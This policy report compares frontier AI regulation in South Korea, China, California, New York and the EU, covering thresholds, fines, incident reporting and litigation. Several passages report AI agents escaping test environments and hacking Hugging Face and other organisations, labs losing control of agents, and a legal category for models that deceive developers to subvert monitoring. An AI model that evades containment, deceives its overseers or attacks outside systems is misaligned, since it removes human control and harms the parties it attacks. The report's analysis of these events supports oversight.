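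The maximum fine is only 30 million won, or about $20,000, according to Park (2026). That is about 0.03% of the $70 million estimated earlier as the computing cost of a training run at the American threshold of 10^26 operations. Cooley's *South Korea’s AI Basic Act* (2026) lists refusing an inspection and violating a corrective order among the grounds for a fine. A developer that neglected its risk assessment would therefore normally face a government order first, and a fine only if it disobeyed. For a large company, the order and the publicity would matter much more than the fine.

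The ministry announced a grace period of at least one year, during which it would investigate companies or impose these fines only in exceptional circumstances, as Chambers' *Recent regulatory trends in AI industry* explains. Ordinary enforcement cannot begin before January 22, 2027. The ministry also planned to have a task force consider revising the law from February 2026.

Businesses had wanted the duties themselves suspended, but the ministry refused, Yoo (2025) reported in *South Korea sticks with draft AI-law decree, pledges flexible management*. The comments it had received focused on definitions, transparency, safety duties and high-impact systems. A start-up that can't tell whether its product is "high-impact" may have to pay for legal advice even if it turns out to have no duties, and a delay in fines does not remove that cost. The International Trade Administration's *South Korea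 AI Basic Act* advises American companies to check their compliance before entering the Korean market.

Critics on the other side think the government has left the law with little force. IAPP's *South Korea’s AI act designed to be all roar, no bite* argues that the decree delays the law's consequences and narrows its reach. It quotes the ministry's aim of an "effect identical to a regulatory moratorium" and notes that the government added the word "Strategy" to the name of the National AI Committee, which oversees the law.

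Most of the evidence of harm in the Korean debate did not concern frontier models. The Stimson Center's *South Korea’s AI Basic Act* discusses the use of AI to make sexual images, mostly of underage girls. Harms of this kind, which had already happened, are the basis for labelling AI-generated images, while the frontier duties are based on possible future harms. Those duties were easy to adopt because no model yet met the threshold. Once a model does, they give the ministry a legal channel for obtaining information, which Japan lacks.

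### China: filing, labels and a voluntary framework

China regulates AI services more strictly than Japan or South Korea, but mostly to address different risks. Since August 2023, companies offering the public generative AI services that could influence public opinion or mobilise people have had to complete a security assessment and file with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator. In practice the regulator reviews the model before the public can use it, so the filing works much like a licence. By the end of March 2025, 346 services had completed the filing.

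The technical standard for these assessments is unusually specific. It lists 31 risks, from incitement against the state and discrimination to violations of privacy and trade secrets. A company needs a bank of at least 2,000 test questions covering all of them, and at least 90% of the model's answers to a random sample of these questions must be acceptable. The model must also refuse at least 95% of a set of questions it should not answer, and no more than 5% of a set it should answer. The 5% limit stops a company from passing with a model that refuses everything.

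Since September 2025, providers have also had to label AI-generated text, images, sound and video. Some labels must be visible to users, and others go into the file's metadata so that platforms can detect them. China has enforced its rules more actively than its neighbours have. The regulator reported acting against more than 3,500 AI products and removing about 960,000 pieces of content in the first stage of a 2025 campaign against the misuse of AI. These self-reported figures mostly concern illegal content and unregistered services, so they are not evidence of how well China controls frontier risks.

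Those risks appear mainly in the AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0, which a national standards committee published in September 2025 under the regulator's guidance. It covers loss of human control, help with nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, and the misuse of open models, and it proposes grading risks by a system's use, capability and scale. The framework is voluntary, so these rules do not legally require a Chinese developer to test whether its model could help someone break into a power station, although the developer must test whether its chatbot produces banned political content.

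Chinese companies and scholars have also debated the burden of regulation, usually in terms of keeping up with the United States. The first draft of the 2023 rules would have made providers guarantee that their training data were truthful and accurate. After objections that no developer could do this, the regulator required only effective measures to improve the data, and exempted research and services not offered to the public. The government put a comprehensive AI law on its legislative plans for 2023 and 2024, then left it off the 2025 plan and continued with narrower rules. Supporters of a comprehensive law wanted clearer duties and limits on officials' discretion, while opponents feared that it would fix obligations too early.

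China has no single counterpart to AISI. In February 2025, around the time of the Paris summit, a group of universities, laboratories and state research bodies, including Tsinghua University and the Shanghai AI Laboratory, presented themselves as the China AI Safety and Development Association. The association gives foreign institutes someone to talk to, and its members do technical research, but it has no published mandate to test every leading model before release. This arrangement allows cooperation without committing the government to a common position, but it also makes it hard for outsiders to know whose findings reach the regulator.

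CAISI's jailbreak tests of DeepSeek's downloaded weights showed that the strict filing system has not made Chinese models hard to misuse. The filing rules apply to a company's public service, but anyone abroad can run the weights without that service's filters.

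## State laws in California and New York

California and New York have gone further than most of the governments at the summits by imposing binding duties on frontier developers. California's legislature acted first, passing a bill in 2024 that would have let the state punish a company for releasing a dangerous model. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it and a year later signed a milder law that relies on disclosure. New York's legislature also passed a strict bill and then accepted a weaker one. The Trump administration has tried to stop states from regulating AI in this way, but Congress has not passed a federal law to replace the state laws.

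### What SB 1047 would have required

State Senator Scott Wiener, a San Francisco Democrat, introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. The final version covered a model if its training used more than 10^26 operations and the computing cost more than $100 million. At Heim and Koessler's estimate of about $70 million for 10^26 operations, a model would have met the cost condition only at about:

(100 ÷ 70) × 10^26 ≈ 1.4 × 10^26 operations

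If computing prices halved, the figure would double to about 2.9 × 10^26. As computing got cheaper, the cost condition would therefore have exempted smaller developers, but also increasingly capable models.

Before training a covered model, a developer would have had to protect it against theft, write a safety protocol, and be able to carry out a "full shutdown", halting the training and every copy under its control. Before releasing the model, the developer would have had to test whether it could cause or materially enable a "critical harm", such as mass casualties from a biological weapon or at least $500 million in damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. The developer could not have released a model that still posed an unreasonable risk of such harm. From 2026, an independent auditor would have checked each developer's compliance every year, and developers would have had 72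 hours to report a safety incident.

Only public officials could enforce these safety duties. If a violation caused injury or damage, or created an imminent threat to public safety, the attorney general could seek a penalty of up to 10% of the cost of the computing used to train the model, or up to 30% for a later violation. If that computing cost $100 million, the maximum penalties would be $10 million and $30 million.

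### The fight over the bill and the veto

Supporters argued that a company racing its competitors gets most of the profit from an early release, while strangers suffer most of the harm from a disaster. Liability, they said, would make the company take that harm into account. Wiener also pointed out that the largest developers had already promised to test their models, so the bill mostly required them to do what they had promised. The computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio supported the bill. Anthropic obtained several amendments and then judged that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks.

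Opponents thought the harms were speculative, since no model had caused anything close to a critical harm. The computer scientist Andrew Ng argued that lawmakers should regulate dangerous uses of AI rather than the underlying technology, because a developer cannot foresee everything that customers will do with a general-purpose model.

Developers of open models had a more specific complaint, because a company cannot recall a model's weights after publishing them. Fei-Fei Li, a computer scientist at Stanford, warned that the bill would discourage companies from sharing models that universities and start-ups depend on. Amendments partly addressed this objection by limiting the shutdown duty to copies the developer controlled and shifting responsibility to anyone who spent more than $10 million on fine-tuning. But developers still had to take reasonable care against misuse, which might have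 ruled out the open release of a truly dangerous model. Supporters thought this was right, while opponents doubted that anyone could reliably identify such models.

OpenAI said that rules for frontier AI should come from the federal government, which is responsible for national security. Eight of California's members of Congress also took the unusual step of intervening in the debate over a state bill, according to Pho's *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (2026).

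The legislature passed SB 1047 by large majorities, but Newsom vetoed it on September 29, 2024. He agreed that California should not wait for a catastrophe before acting. His main objection was that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models, which could give the public a false sense of security if smaller, specialised models proved just as dangerous. He also objected that the bill applied strict standards to even the basic functions of a large system, regardless of how people used it. He wanted a law better supported by evidence.

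Newsom's first objection was an argument for a broader law, and the law he later signed has the same threshold of 10^26 operations. His second objection was stronger, because SB 1047 used a crude threshold to restrict releases, while Biden's order used one only to require reports.

### The expert report of June 2025

After the veto, Newsom convened a working group led by Li, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment, and Jennifer Tour Chayes of the University of California, Berkeley. Its final report, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), did not endorse any bill. It recommended a "trust but verify" approach, in which companies manage their own risks but must give outsiders the means to check their claims.

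The working group reasoned that a developer knows far more than the government about what its models can do and has a commercial reason to keep bad news private. It compared this with tobacco companies, which publicly denied what their own research had shown about smoking. It recommended that AI developers publish their safety practices and test results, that the law protect whistleblowers and independent researchers, and that a government body collect incident reports.

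Both sides of the SB 1047 debate could accept this because neither had to concede how likely a catastrophe was. People who doubted the danger and people who feared it could each expect the disclosures to support their view. On July 9, 2025, Senator Scott Wiener used the recommendations to expand another of his bills, SB 53, according to his statement *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*. The California State Assembly described the result as "very light-touch" and much narrower than SB 1047. Newsom signed it exactly one year after his veto of SB 1047.

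### Who SB 53 covers

California's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) defines two groups of companies. A "frontier developer" has trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10^26 operations, counting later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. A "large frontier developer" also had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year, including its affiliates' revenue.

Most of the duties apply only to large developers. A new company that had raised billions from investors but sold very little would avoid them, however capable its model was. It would still have to publish basic facts about each new model and report critical safety incidents, but the law's fines apply only to large developers.

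By January 1, 2027, and every year after that, the state's Department of Technology must recommend whether to change these definitions. SB 1047 would have gone further by letting a state agency change the compute threshold.

### Frameworks and reports

A large developer must publish a safety framework that covers ten subjects. These include its capability thresholds, its safeguards, its use of outside evaluators, its protection of model weights, and the risk that a model used inside the company will get around oversight. The developer must review the framework every year. If it makes a material change, it must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

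The law also requires developers to follow their own frameworks, which makes voluntary promises enforceable. But each company still sets its own level of safety, and detailed promises carry more legal risk than vague ones. Publication partly offsets this incentive to be vague, because customers, journalists and competitors can see how little a vague framework commits a company to.

When a large developer releases a new frontier model, it must publish summaries of its catastrophic risk assessments, their results, and the extent to which outside evaluators were involved. It may redact trade secrets and security details if it explains the redactions. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule it chooses, it must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a confidential summary of any assessment of the risks from its internal use of its models, including models it has not released.

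### Incidents, whistleblowers and fines

A developer has 15 days after discovering a critical safety incident to tell the Office of Emergency Services. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, it has 24 hours to tell a suitable authority, such as the police. Four kinds of event count:

- someone steals, alters or gains access to model weights without permission, and this results in death or injury
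- a catastrophic risk, as the law defines it, materialises and causes harm
- a developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury
- a model deceives its developer in order to subvert controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk

Only the last of these lets the state learn of a danger before it hurts anyone. Stealing the weights of the world's most capable model would not qualify if nobody had been injured.

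SB 53 also bars developers from punishing certain employees who tell the authorities or managers about a violation of the act or a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. Large developers must provide an anonymous internal channel for such reports. If an employee sues and shows that a report contributed to a dismissal, the company must prove by "clear and convincing evidence" that it would have dismissed the employee anyway.

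These protections cover only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. Winshell (2025) reports in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* that late amendments narrowed the group. An engineer outside the safety team who noticed a danger would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law, which protects reports of illegal conduct. That is a serious gap, because a dangerous decision about a frontier model may not be illegal.

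Only the attorney general can seek fines, which are capped at $1 million per violation, or 0.2% of annual revenue for the smallest company classed as large. One fine would barely affect a large company, although several violations could add up and the publicity might cost more.

### Compliance in the first year

SB 53 took effect on January 1, 2026, but there is little public evidence of how well companies comply. The Office of Emergency Services does not have to produce its first anonymised summary of incident reports until 2027, and individual reports are exempt from the state's public records law. Public figures on the cost of compliance are also lacking, though it is probably low for the largest developers, since most of them were already publishing frameworks.

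One early dispute showed how hard it can be to enforce a company's duty to follow its own framework, since the company that writes the rules has an advantage in arguing what they mean. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had violated SB 53 by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that its framework required for models with high cyber capability. OpenAI replied that the framework required those safeguards only for models that could also work autonomously for long periods, and acknowledged that the wording was ambiguous.

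ARI's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) argues more broadly that the law has no systematic way to verify compliance, so the state depends on news reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. An earlier version of the bill would have required independent audits from 2030, but legislators removed that requirement. In *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line*, Winshell (2025) says that lobbying by the technology industry weakened the bill. ARI also quotes Newsom as saying that the bill "does a little, not enough".

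The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* reports criticism that the law's requirements could burden developers and inhibit innovation. This criticism is hard to sustain because the current law exempts small companies from most duties and never requires permission to release a model. *Regulating the Frontier*, from AEI, a research group that generally favours free markets, argues that mandatory transparency is the right starting point because the technology changes too fast for detailed rules.

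### The law and the Hugging Face attack

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped onto the internet and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. California said the attack did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold, according to Pho. Nobody was killed or injured, and the damage was far below $1 billion. The category for deceptive models was the closest fit, but it requires both deception of the developer and a materially higher catastrophic risk.

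Wiener told Pho's newspaper that Newsom should have signed SB 1047. The bill would probably have required a report, because it defined safety incidents to include a model acting autonomously without a user's request, or a critical failure of controls, if either increased the risk of critical harm. It is less clear whether the bill would have prevented the attack. Its ban on using a model that posed an unreasonable risk exempted use solely for training or reasonable evaluation, and these agents were being evaluated. The bill would still have required a safety protocol and the ability to shut the model down.

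The attack led OpenAI to ask California in August to strengthen SB 53, a law it had opposed (Constantin 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). The company asked that the framework "be amended to expand safeguards" (Chen 2026, *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*). The simplest fix would be to require a report whenever a model escapes its test environment or attacks an outside system, even if no one is hurt. This would add little burden, and the state would learn of near misses as well as disasters.

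### New York's RAISE Act

New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025, before California's legislature passed SB 53. The New York bill was closer to SB 1047 than SB 53 was. It would have barred large developers from releasing a frontier model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with fines of up to $30 million for repeated violations.

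Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 after legislators agreed to amendments that brought it much closer to California's law. The amendments, which legislators passed in early 2026, removed the ban on release, cut the fines by 90%, and adopted California's revenue test.

| | SB 1047 (vetoed) | SB 53 | RAISE Act as passed in June 2025 | RAISE Act as amended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
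| Main test for coverage | 10^26 operations and $100 million in computing | 10^26 operations; most duties need $500 million in revenue | 10^26 operations and $100 million in computing | 10^26 operations and $500 million in revenue |
| Ban on release at unreasonable risk | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Normal deadline for reporting an incident | 72 hours | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Maximum fine | 10% of training compute cost, then 30% | $1 million per violation | $10 million, then $30 million | $1 million, then $3 million |
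| In force | Never | January 1, 2026 | Never in this form | January 1, 2027 |

The amended act is stricter than SB 53 in some respects. Its shorter reporting deadline gives officials a better chance of responding during an incident, although a first report after three days will often be incomplete. The act also creates an office in New York's Department of Financial Services that oversees large developers and can write further rules. California divides the work between its emergency office, which receives reports, and its attorney general, who brings lawsuits. New York's office could develop more expertise, but companies are less certain about what it will require.

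Other states have followed the same model. Illinois has enacted a frontier AI law, according to AEI, and *Toward a Federal Framework*, by the Washington policy research centre CSIS, lists bills in Michigan and Massachusetts. CSIS sees an emerging consensus that developers should adopt and publish safety frameworks, even though the federal government has opposed the state laws.

### California sues OpenAI

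On November 16, 2026, Attorney General Rob Bonta sued the OpenAI Foundation and the company OpenAI Group in San Francisco Superior Court over the Hugging Face attack and other incidents. The California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026) shows that he had demanded information from OpenAI on September 30.

The California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* brings the case under the state's Unfair Competition Law and public nuisance law, both much older than frontier AI, rather than under SB 53. The Unfair Competition Law prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. Its ban on "unlawful" practices lets a plaintiff rely on violations of other statutes, so the case could still involve SB 53.

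California argues that OpenAI committed fraud by telling the public it tested its models in secure environments under constant watch, when it had removed the models' safeguards and missed signs of escape. According to the complaint, OpenAI admitted to Bonta's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during tests. The state says the company had publicly disclosed only 27 of these incidents (Xinhua, *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures*, 2026). It also accuses OpenAI of obstructing the investigation by answering subpoenas with blog posts and heavily edited messages (Johnson, *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree*, 2026).

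A public nuisance is an interference with rights that a community shares, such as a factory's pollution of a river. Bonta argues that unsafe tests of capable models endanger everyone who relies on an internet-connected computer. Courts have disagreed about how far the doctrine extends. A California appeals court applied it to makers of lead paint in 2017, but Oklahoma's supreme court refused in 2021 to apply it to a maker of opioid painkillers. The doctrine is in some ways easier to apply to an AI developer that loses control of its own agents, because the agents act from the developer's computers and no customer has misused a product.

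The state wants a court to order OpenAI to stop the alleged practices and remove the danger. It also seeks restitution, the surrender of profits from the violations, and $2,500 from each defendant for each violation of the Unfair Competition Law. At that rate, penalties for 400 violations would equal the $1 million maximum for a single violation of SB 53, but courts can count violations by the number of people misled. If 100,000 users were misled, the penalty could reach $250 million for each defendant. The power to seek an order probably matters more to the state, because SB 53's penalty section provides only for fines.

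OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, replied that the suit seemed to single out the company for a problem every major AI laboratory had identified. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports that he also pointed to the technical and independent reports OpenAI had published since the attack, its stronger safeguards, and a new framework for spotting agents that act against instructions. He said the company would keep working with Bonta's office on industry-wide safety standards.

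If Bonta can prove that the statements were misleading, the fact that other developers have the same problem would not excuse them. But the shared problem does point to a weakness of regulation by lawsuit. A court rules on one developer's past conduct and the others have to guess how the ruling applies to them, whereas a statute sets out every developer's duties in advance. Four nonprofits have tried to address this with their own suit. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) names Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI companies as well as OpenAI.

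States with very different politics also use general laws against AI companies. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) describes coordinated suits that eight states, including Arkansas, Idaho and West Virginia, filed against OpenAI in October. The suits concern harm to chatbot users, especially children, rather than frontier risks.

### The federal challenge

Preemption means that federal law overrides state law. In 2025 the House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on enforcing most state AI laws as part of a large budget bill, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it. Republican leaders then considered adding preemption to the annual defence bill. A bipartisan group of 36 attorneys general opposed the idea in November (California Department of Justice, *Attorney General Bonta, Bipartisan Coalition Urge Congress to Stand Up*, 2025), and Congress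 left it out.

President Trump responded with an executive order on December 11, 2025. He told the attorney general to create an AI Litigation Task Force within 30 days to challenge state AI laws in court, on the grounds that they unconstitutionally regulate interstate commerce, conflict with federal rules or are otherwise unlawful. The Commerce Department had to list state laws it considered burdensome, and states with such laws could lose some federal broadband money. Trump also asked the Federal Communications Commission to consider a national disclosure standard for AI models that would override state ones.

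An executive order cannot cancel a state law by itself. The task force has to persuade a judge, and the interstate commerce argument is hard to win. In 2023 the Supreme Court rejected a challenge to a California law on the treatment of pigs, even though almost all the pork it affected came from other states. SB 53 does not discriminate against companies from other states, and most of the leading American developers are in California.

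A free speech challenge might have a better chance, because SB 53 compels companies to publish statements about their risks. In 2024 a federal appeals court blocked parts of another California law that made social media companies report how they handled hate speech and misinformation. A judge could distinguish a factual report on safety tests from a report on such controversial topics, but the boundary is uncertain.

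The Justice Department established the task force in January 2026. In April the department joined a lawsuit by Elon Musk's company xAI against a Colorado law that covers algorithmic discrimination rather than frontier safety. SB 53 was still in force at the end of the year. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report from November, advises California on how to implement it.

In March 2026 the White House published legislative recommendations asking Congress to override state laws that place undue burdens on AI and to stop states from regulating AI development, which it considered inherently interstate. States would keep laws that protect children, rules for their own use of AI, and general laws such as those against fraud. The White House opposed a new federal regulator for AI. Also in March, Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, published a draft bill that combined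 preemption of state laws with a federal duty of care for AI developers.

Neither approach had replaced the state frontier laws by November 2026. Preemption like that in the White House proposal would directly threaten SB 53 and the RAISE Act, since both regulate developers. It would probably not end suits like Bonta's, which rely on general law. Congress could then remove the clearest duties while leaving companies exposed to such suits, the least predictable form of enforcement.

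### Fifty regimes or none

The case for a single national law is that developers cannot easily train a different version of a frontier model for each state, so the strictest state effectively sets the rule for the whole country, including people who cannot vote there. State officials also lack the federal government's classified knowledge of weapons and foreign hackers. California accepted some of this reasoning in SB 53, which overrides local rules on the same subject and lets developers meet its incident-reporting duty by following an equivalent federal standard once the state has approved one.

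The paperwork alone would not be very expensive. The Commerce Department's estimate for Biden's proposed reporting rule implied about 333 hours a year for each company. If all 50 states imposed a separate duty of that size, the total would be:

50 × 333 ≈ 16,700 hours a year

This work requires about eight full-time employees, which a company with $500 million in revenue can afford. Conflicting state rules would be a greater burden. If one state banned the release of a model that the other 49 allowed, the developer might have to withhold it everywhere or try to block users in that state. The original RAISE Act could have caused this problem, but the amended version contains no such ban. The frontier laws of California and New York are similar enough that a company that meets the stricter rule on each point will largely comply with both.

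Opponents of state regulation usually count all AI laws together, including those on hiring, chatbots for children and faked images. Laws on these subjects differ much more from state to state than frontier safety laws do, and they can affect small businesses. The argument for uniformity is therefore stronger for them than for frontier safety laws, which apply only to a few rich companies.

The absence of a federal law also has drawbacks. CAISI's agreements with developers are voluntary, and most of its results are secret. If Congress preempted the state laws without replacing them, American developers would lose their main legal duty to publish a safety framework and follow it. *Trust but Verify* argues that California's experience can instead provide evidence for a later federal policy, which is an advantage of letting a few states go first.

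A federal law modelled on SB 53 would remove most of the conflict between states while keeping the disclosure requirements. ARI opposes such a law if it also stops states from going further. California legislators can fix a weak state law within a year, as OpenAI has asked them to do, but a weak federal law that overrode state laws would stay in place until Congress acted again.

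## The European Union's duties for the most capable models

Unlike the United States, the European Union has a single law for frontier models, the AI Act, which applies in all 27 member states. The Act entered into force on August 1, 2024, and its rules for general-purpose models have applied since August 2, 2025. The European Commission, the EU's executive body, gained the power to enforce these rules a year later, on August 2, 2026. It can now demand documents, test models and impose fines.

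### Two levels of duty

The Act gives every provider of a general-purpose model some basic duties and adds stricter ones for models with systemic risk. A provider is a company, based anywhere, that develops such a model, or has one developed, and offers it in the EU under its own name. As a working test, the European Commission's *General FAQ* counts a model as general-purpose if its training used more than 10^23 FLOP and it can generate language or turn text into images or video. A model with about one billion parameters typically reaches that amount of compute when trained on a large dataset.

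Providers at this level must keep technical documentation for regulators, tell businesses that build on the model what it can and cannot do, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training material. If they release the model under a free and open-source licence, only the last two duties apply.

The stricter duties apply to models with high-impact capabilities, which the Act presumes a model has if its training used more than 10^25 FLOP. Open-source models are not exempt from these duties. A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of its model crossing the threshold or of learning that it will, so the notice may be due before training ends.

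The provider can try to rebut the presumption when it notifies the Commission. Suppose a company used 2 × 10^25 FLOP on a badly designed training run and ended up with a model far behind the best ones. It could submit test results showing that the model lacks high-impact capabilities. The company has to prove its case, and its duties end only when the Commission tells it that the rebuttal has succeeded. If the Commission rejects the arguments, the duties apply from the moment the model crossed the threshold.

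The Commission can also designate a model below 10^25 FLOP, on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of scientists. The criteria, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Annex XIII*, include the number of parameters and the quality of the training data. According to the European Commission's official copy of *Article 52*, the provider of a designated model can ask for a reassessment after six months if it has new reasons. These procedures partly address Hooker's objection to compute thresholds, because officials can add models that the threshold misses and can remove a designation after reassessment.

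Businesses that adapt someone else's model rarely become providers themselves. The Commission's guidelines set the limit at one third of the computation used to train the original. For the largest Llama 3 model this is:

(3.8 × 10^25) ÷ 3 ≈ 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP

Almost no customer spends that much on fine-tuning.

### The four duties and the Code of Practice

*Article 55*, as reproduced by the Future of Life Institute, sets four duties for providers of models with systemic risk. They must evaluate the models with state-of-the-art methods and mitigate risks from the models' development, release and use. They must also report serious incidents "without undue delay" and secure both the models and the computers they run on.

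The article does not set an acceptable level of risk or a deadline in days. Most of that detail is in the voluntary *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, which independent experts drafted and the Commission published on July 10, 2025. Its Safety and Security chapter (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) covers models with systemic risk. A company can follow the Code or show the Commission that it complies in some other adequate way. Following the Code spares a company from justifying its own method, but it is not conclusive proof of compliance.

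### Managing risk under the Code

A developer that signs the chapter must first write a safety framework and send an unredacted copy to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. It must then complete a four-step assessment before releasing a model.

When identifying systemic risks, every developer must consider four: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; loss of control; large-scale cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation of large populations or important decision-makers. It must also look for other systemic risks, such as those to public health or fundamental rights, and write scenarios of how each risk could lead to harm.

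To analyse the risks, the developer collects outside information, such as incident records and forecasts, and tests the model. The tests must include open-ended exploration, because a fixed list of questions cannot reveal an ability that nobody expected. The developer then estimates how likely and how severe the harm would be, and can express the result in numbers or in words such as "moderate".

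**The developer must decide whether the risk is acceptable.** For each of the four main risks, it defines measurable tiers of capability, including at least one that the model has not reached. For cyberattacks, a lower tier might be the ability to break into a small undefended network, and a higher tier the ability to break into a well-defended one. The developer's framework describes the safeguards each tier requires. The developer must also leave a safety margin, because its testers may not have drawn out the model's best performance or attackers may get around a safeguard. If the risk is unacceptable, the developer must not go ahead with developing, releasing or using the model until it has reduced the risk.

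To reduce the risks, the developer might remove dangerous material from the training data, train the model to refuse certain requests, or limit access to vetted users. It must also protect the model's weights from theft, at least by insiders and by groups comparable to ten experienced hackers with several months and up to €1 million. The Code does not expressly require protection against foreign intelligence services, which have far more money, unless the developer expects them to attack. A model is exempt from the security measures if anyone can already download a more capable one, since a thief would gain little by stealing it. After adding safeguards, the developer assesses the risks again.

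As in California, companies set their own level of acceptable risk, but in the EU a regulator receives their reasoning and can challenge it.

### Reports and incidents

By the time a developer releases a model, it must give the AI Office a Model Report containing this reasoning. In the report, the developer explains why the risks are acceptable and what would invalidate that conclusion. The report includes the test results, any reports by outside evaluators, and at least five random samples of the model's inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. Officials can use the samples to check whether the developer has interpreted its tests fairly. A developer normally has to update the report every six months for its most capable models.

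The public sees much less, because companies must publish summaries of their frameworks and reports only where this is necessary to assess or mitigate systemic risk.

The deadline for reporting an incident depends on the harm, and starts when the company learns that its model was involved:

| Incident | First report due within |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
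| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of model weights | 5 days |
| Death of a person | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a violation of fundamental rights | 15 days |

The company then updates the AI Office at least every four weeks and sends a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident. A serious theft of weights counts as an incident even if nobody is injured, a case SB 53 does not cover. Near misses have no separate deadline, but if one casts doubt on the company's safety case, the company must produce a new Model Report.

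### Where the law requires proportionality

Article 56 of the Act requires the Code's measures to be proportionate to the risks. Samwald and colleagues apply this mainly to the amount of scrutiny, so a riskier model needs more detailed documentation. A developer can also reuse earlier assessments that are still valid.

The Code sets lighter duties for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than one the developer has already assessed. The new model must score no higher on relevant benchmarks, apart from minor increases that do not materially raise the risk, and must have no other feature likely to make it more dangerous. The developer can then skip the six-monthly updates, the public summary and the duty to give outside evaluators free access. This saves work on models that add almost no risk, though successive minor increases could still add up.

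Small and medium-sized firms (fewer than 250 employees) and small mid-caps (fewer than 750) can shorten their Model Reports. They can put one board member in charge of overseeing risk instead of a committee, and ask the AI Office for help with outside evaluations. They still have to assess and mitigate the risks. This design is better than California's revenue test because a model's danger does not depend on its developer's sales.

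The Code also cites the precautionary principle. When scientific data are too poor for a complete assessment, developers should consider where trends in capability and use are heading. A company that thinks the Commission has applied this principle too strictly can challenge a fine at the EU's Court of Justice, which can cancel, reduce or increase it. European companies can therefore argue about proportionality in court, while in the United States the argument is mostly political.

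### Who signed

The European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists 21 companies that signed the whole Code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI signed only the safety chapter, saying that other parts of the Act and the Code would harm innovation and that the copyright provisions overreached. None of the leading Chinese developers, such as DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot AI, is on the list.

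Meta is the most prominent American company that refused the Code. Its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, said in July 2025 that the Code created legal uncertainties for developers and went far beyond the Act. His second claim has some basis, because the Code includes free access for outside evaluators and a five-day deadline for reporting a cyberattack, neither of which Article 55 mentions. But the Code is voluntary, and Meta still has the same duties under the Act. It has to persuade the Commission that its own methods are adequate, which may take more work than following the Code.

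Mistral signed the Code even though it had not published the safety framework it promised in Seoul. It could do so because the Code lets developers keep their frameworks largely confidential. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, suggested that the safety chapter might still shape what people expect of developers worldwide.

### The AI Office and its powers

The AI Office had about 140 staff in 2026, 40 of whom worked on AI safety, according to Agence Europe. Its evaluation unit had 36 people when enforcement began (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). That is a small team to check the most advanced models of every company selling in Europe, although the office can also hire outside experts.

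Its legal powers are much stronger than those of the British and American institutes. Wilson Sonsini (2026), a law firm, lists them: the office can request information, obtain access to models for evaluation, require corrective measures, and impose fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The percentage becomes the higher figure at a turnover of:

€15 million ÷ 0.03 = €500 million

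A company with sales of €20 billion could face a fine of €600 million. The Commission can also restrict a model's sale or order the provider to withdraw it, so officials can stop a dangerous model after release even though the Act does not require permission beforehand.

The need for a right of access became clear in the spring of 2026. OpenAI gave the Commission access to a new model, while officials were still seeking access to Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic had offered the EU's cybersecurity agency access. IAPP quoted Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier as saying that the Commission would make sure it got access to Mythos, if needed, once its powers began in August.

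### The first months of enforcement

On August 24, 2026, the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information. More than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia received them, according to *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026). *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* (Mätzler) explains that providers of models with systemic risk had to answer additional questions about their duties under Article 55. The office also opened channels for complaints and whistleblowers, and appointed a lead scientific adviser to support model testing.

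The summer's escapes were the first real test of the law. OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face in July, and Anthropic disclosed that Claude had reached the internet during testing and attacked three organisations. According to *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026), Brando Benifei, who helped steer the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the Hugging Face attack from a company's blog post. He wanted the AI Office to be more active.

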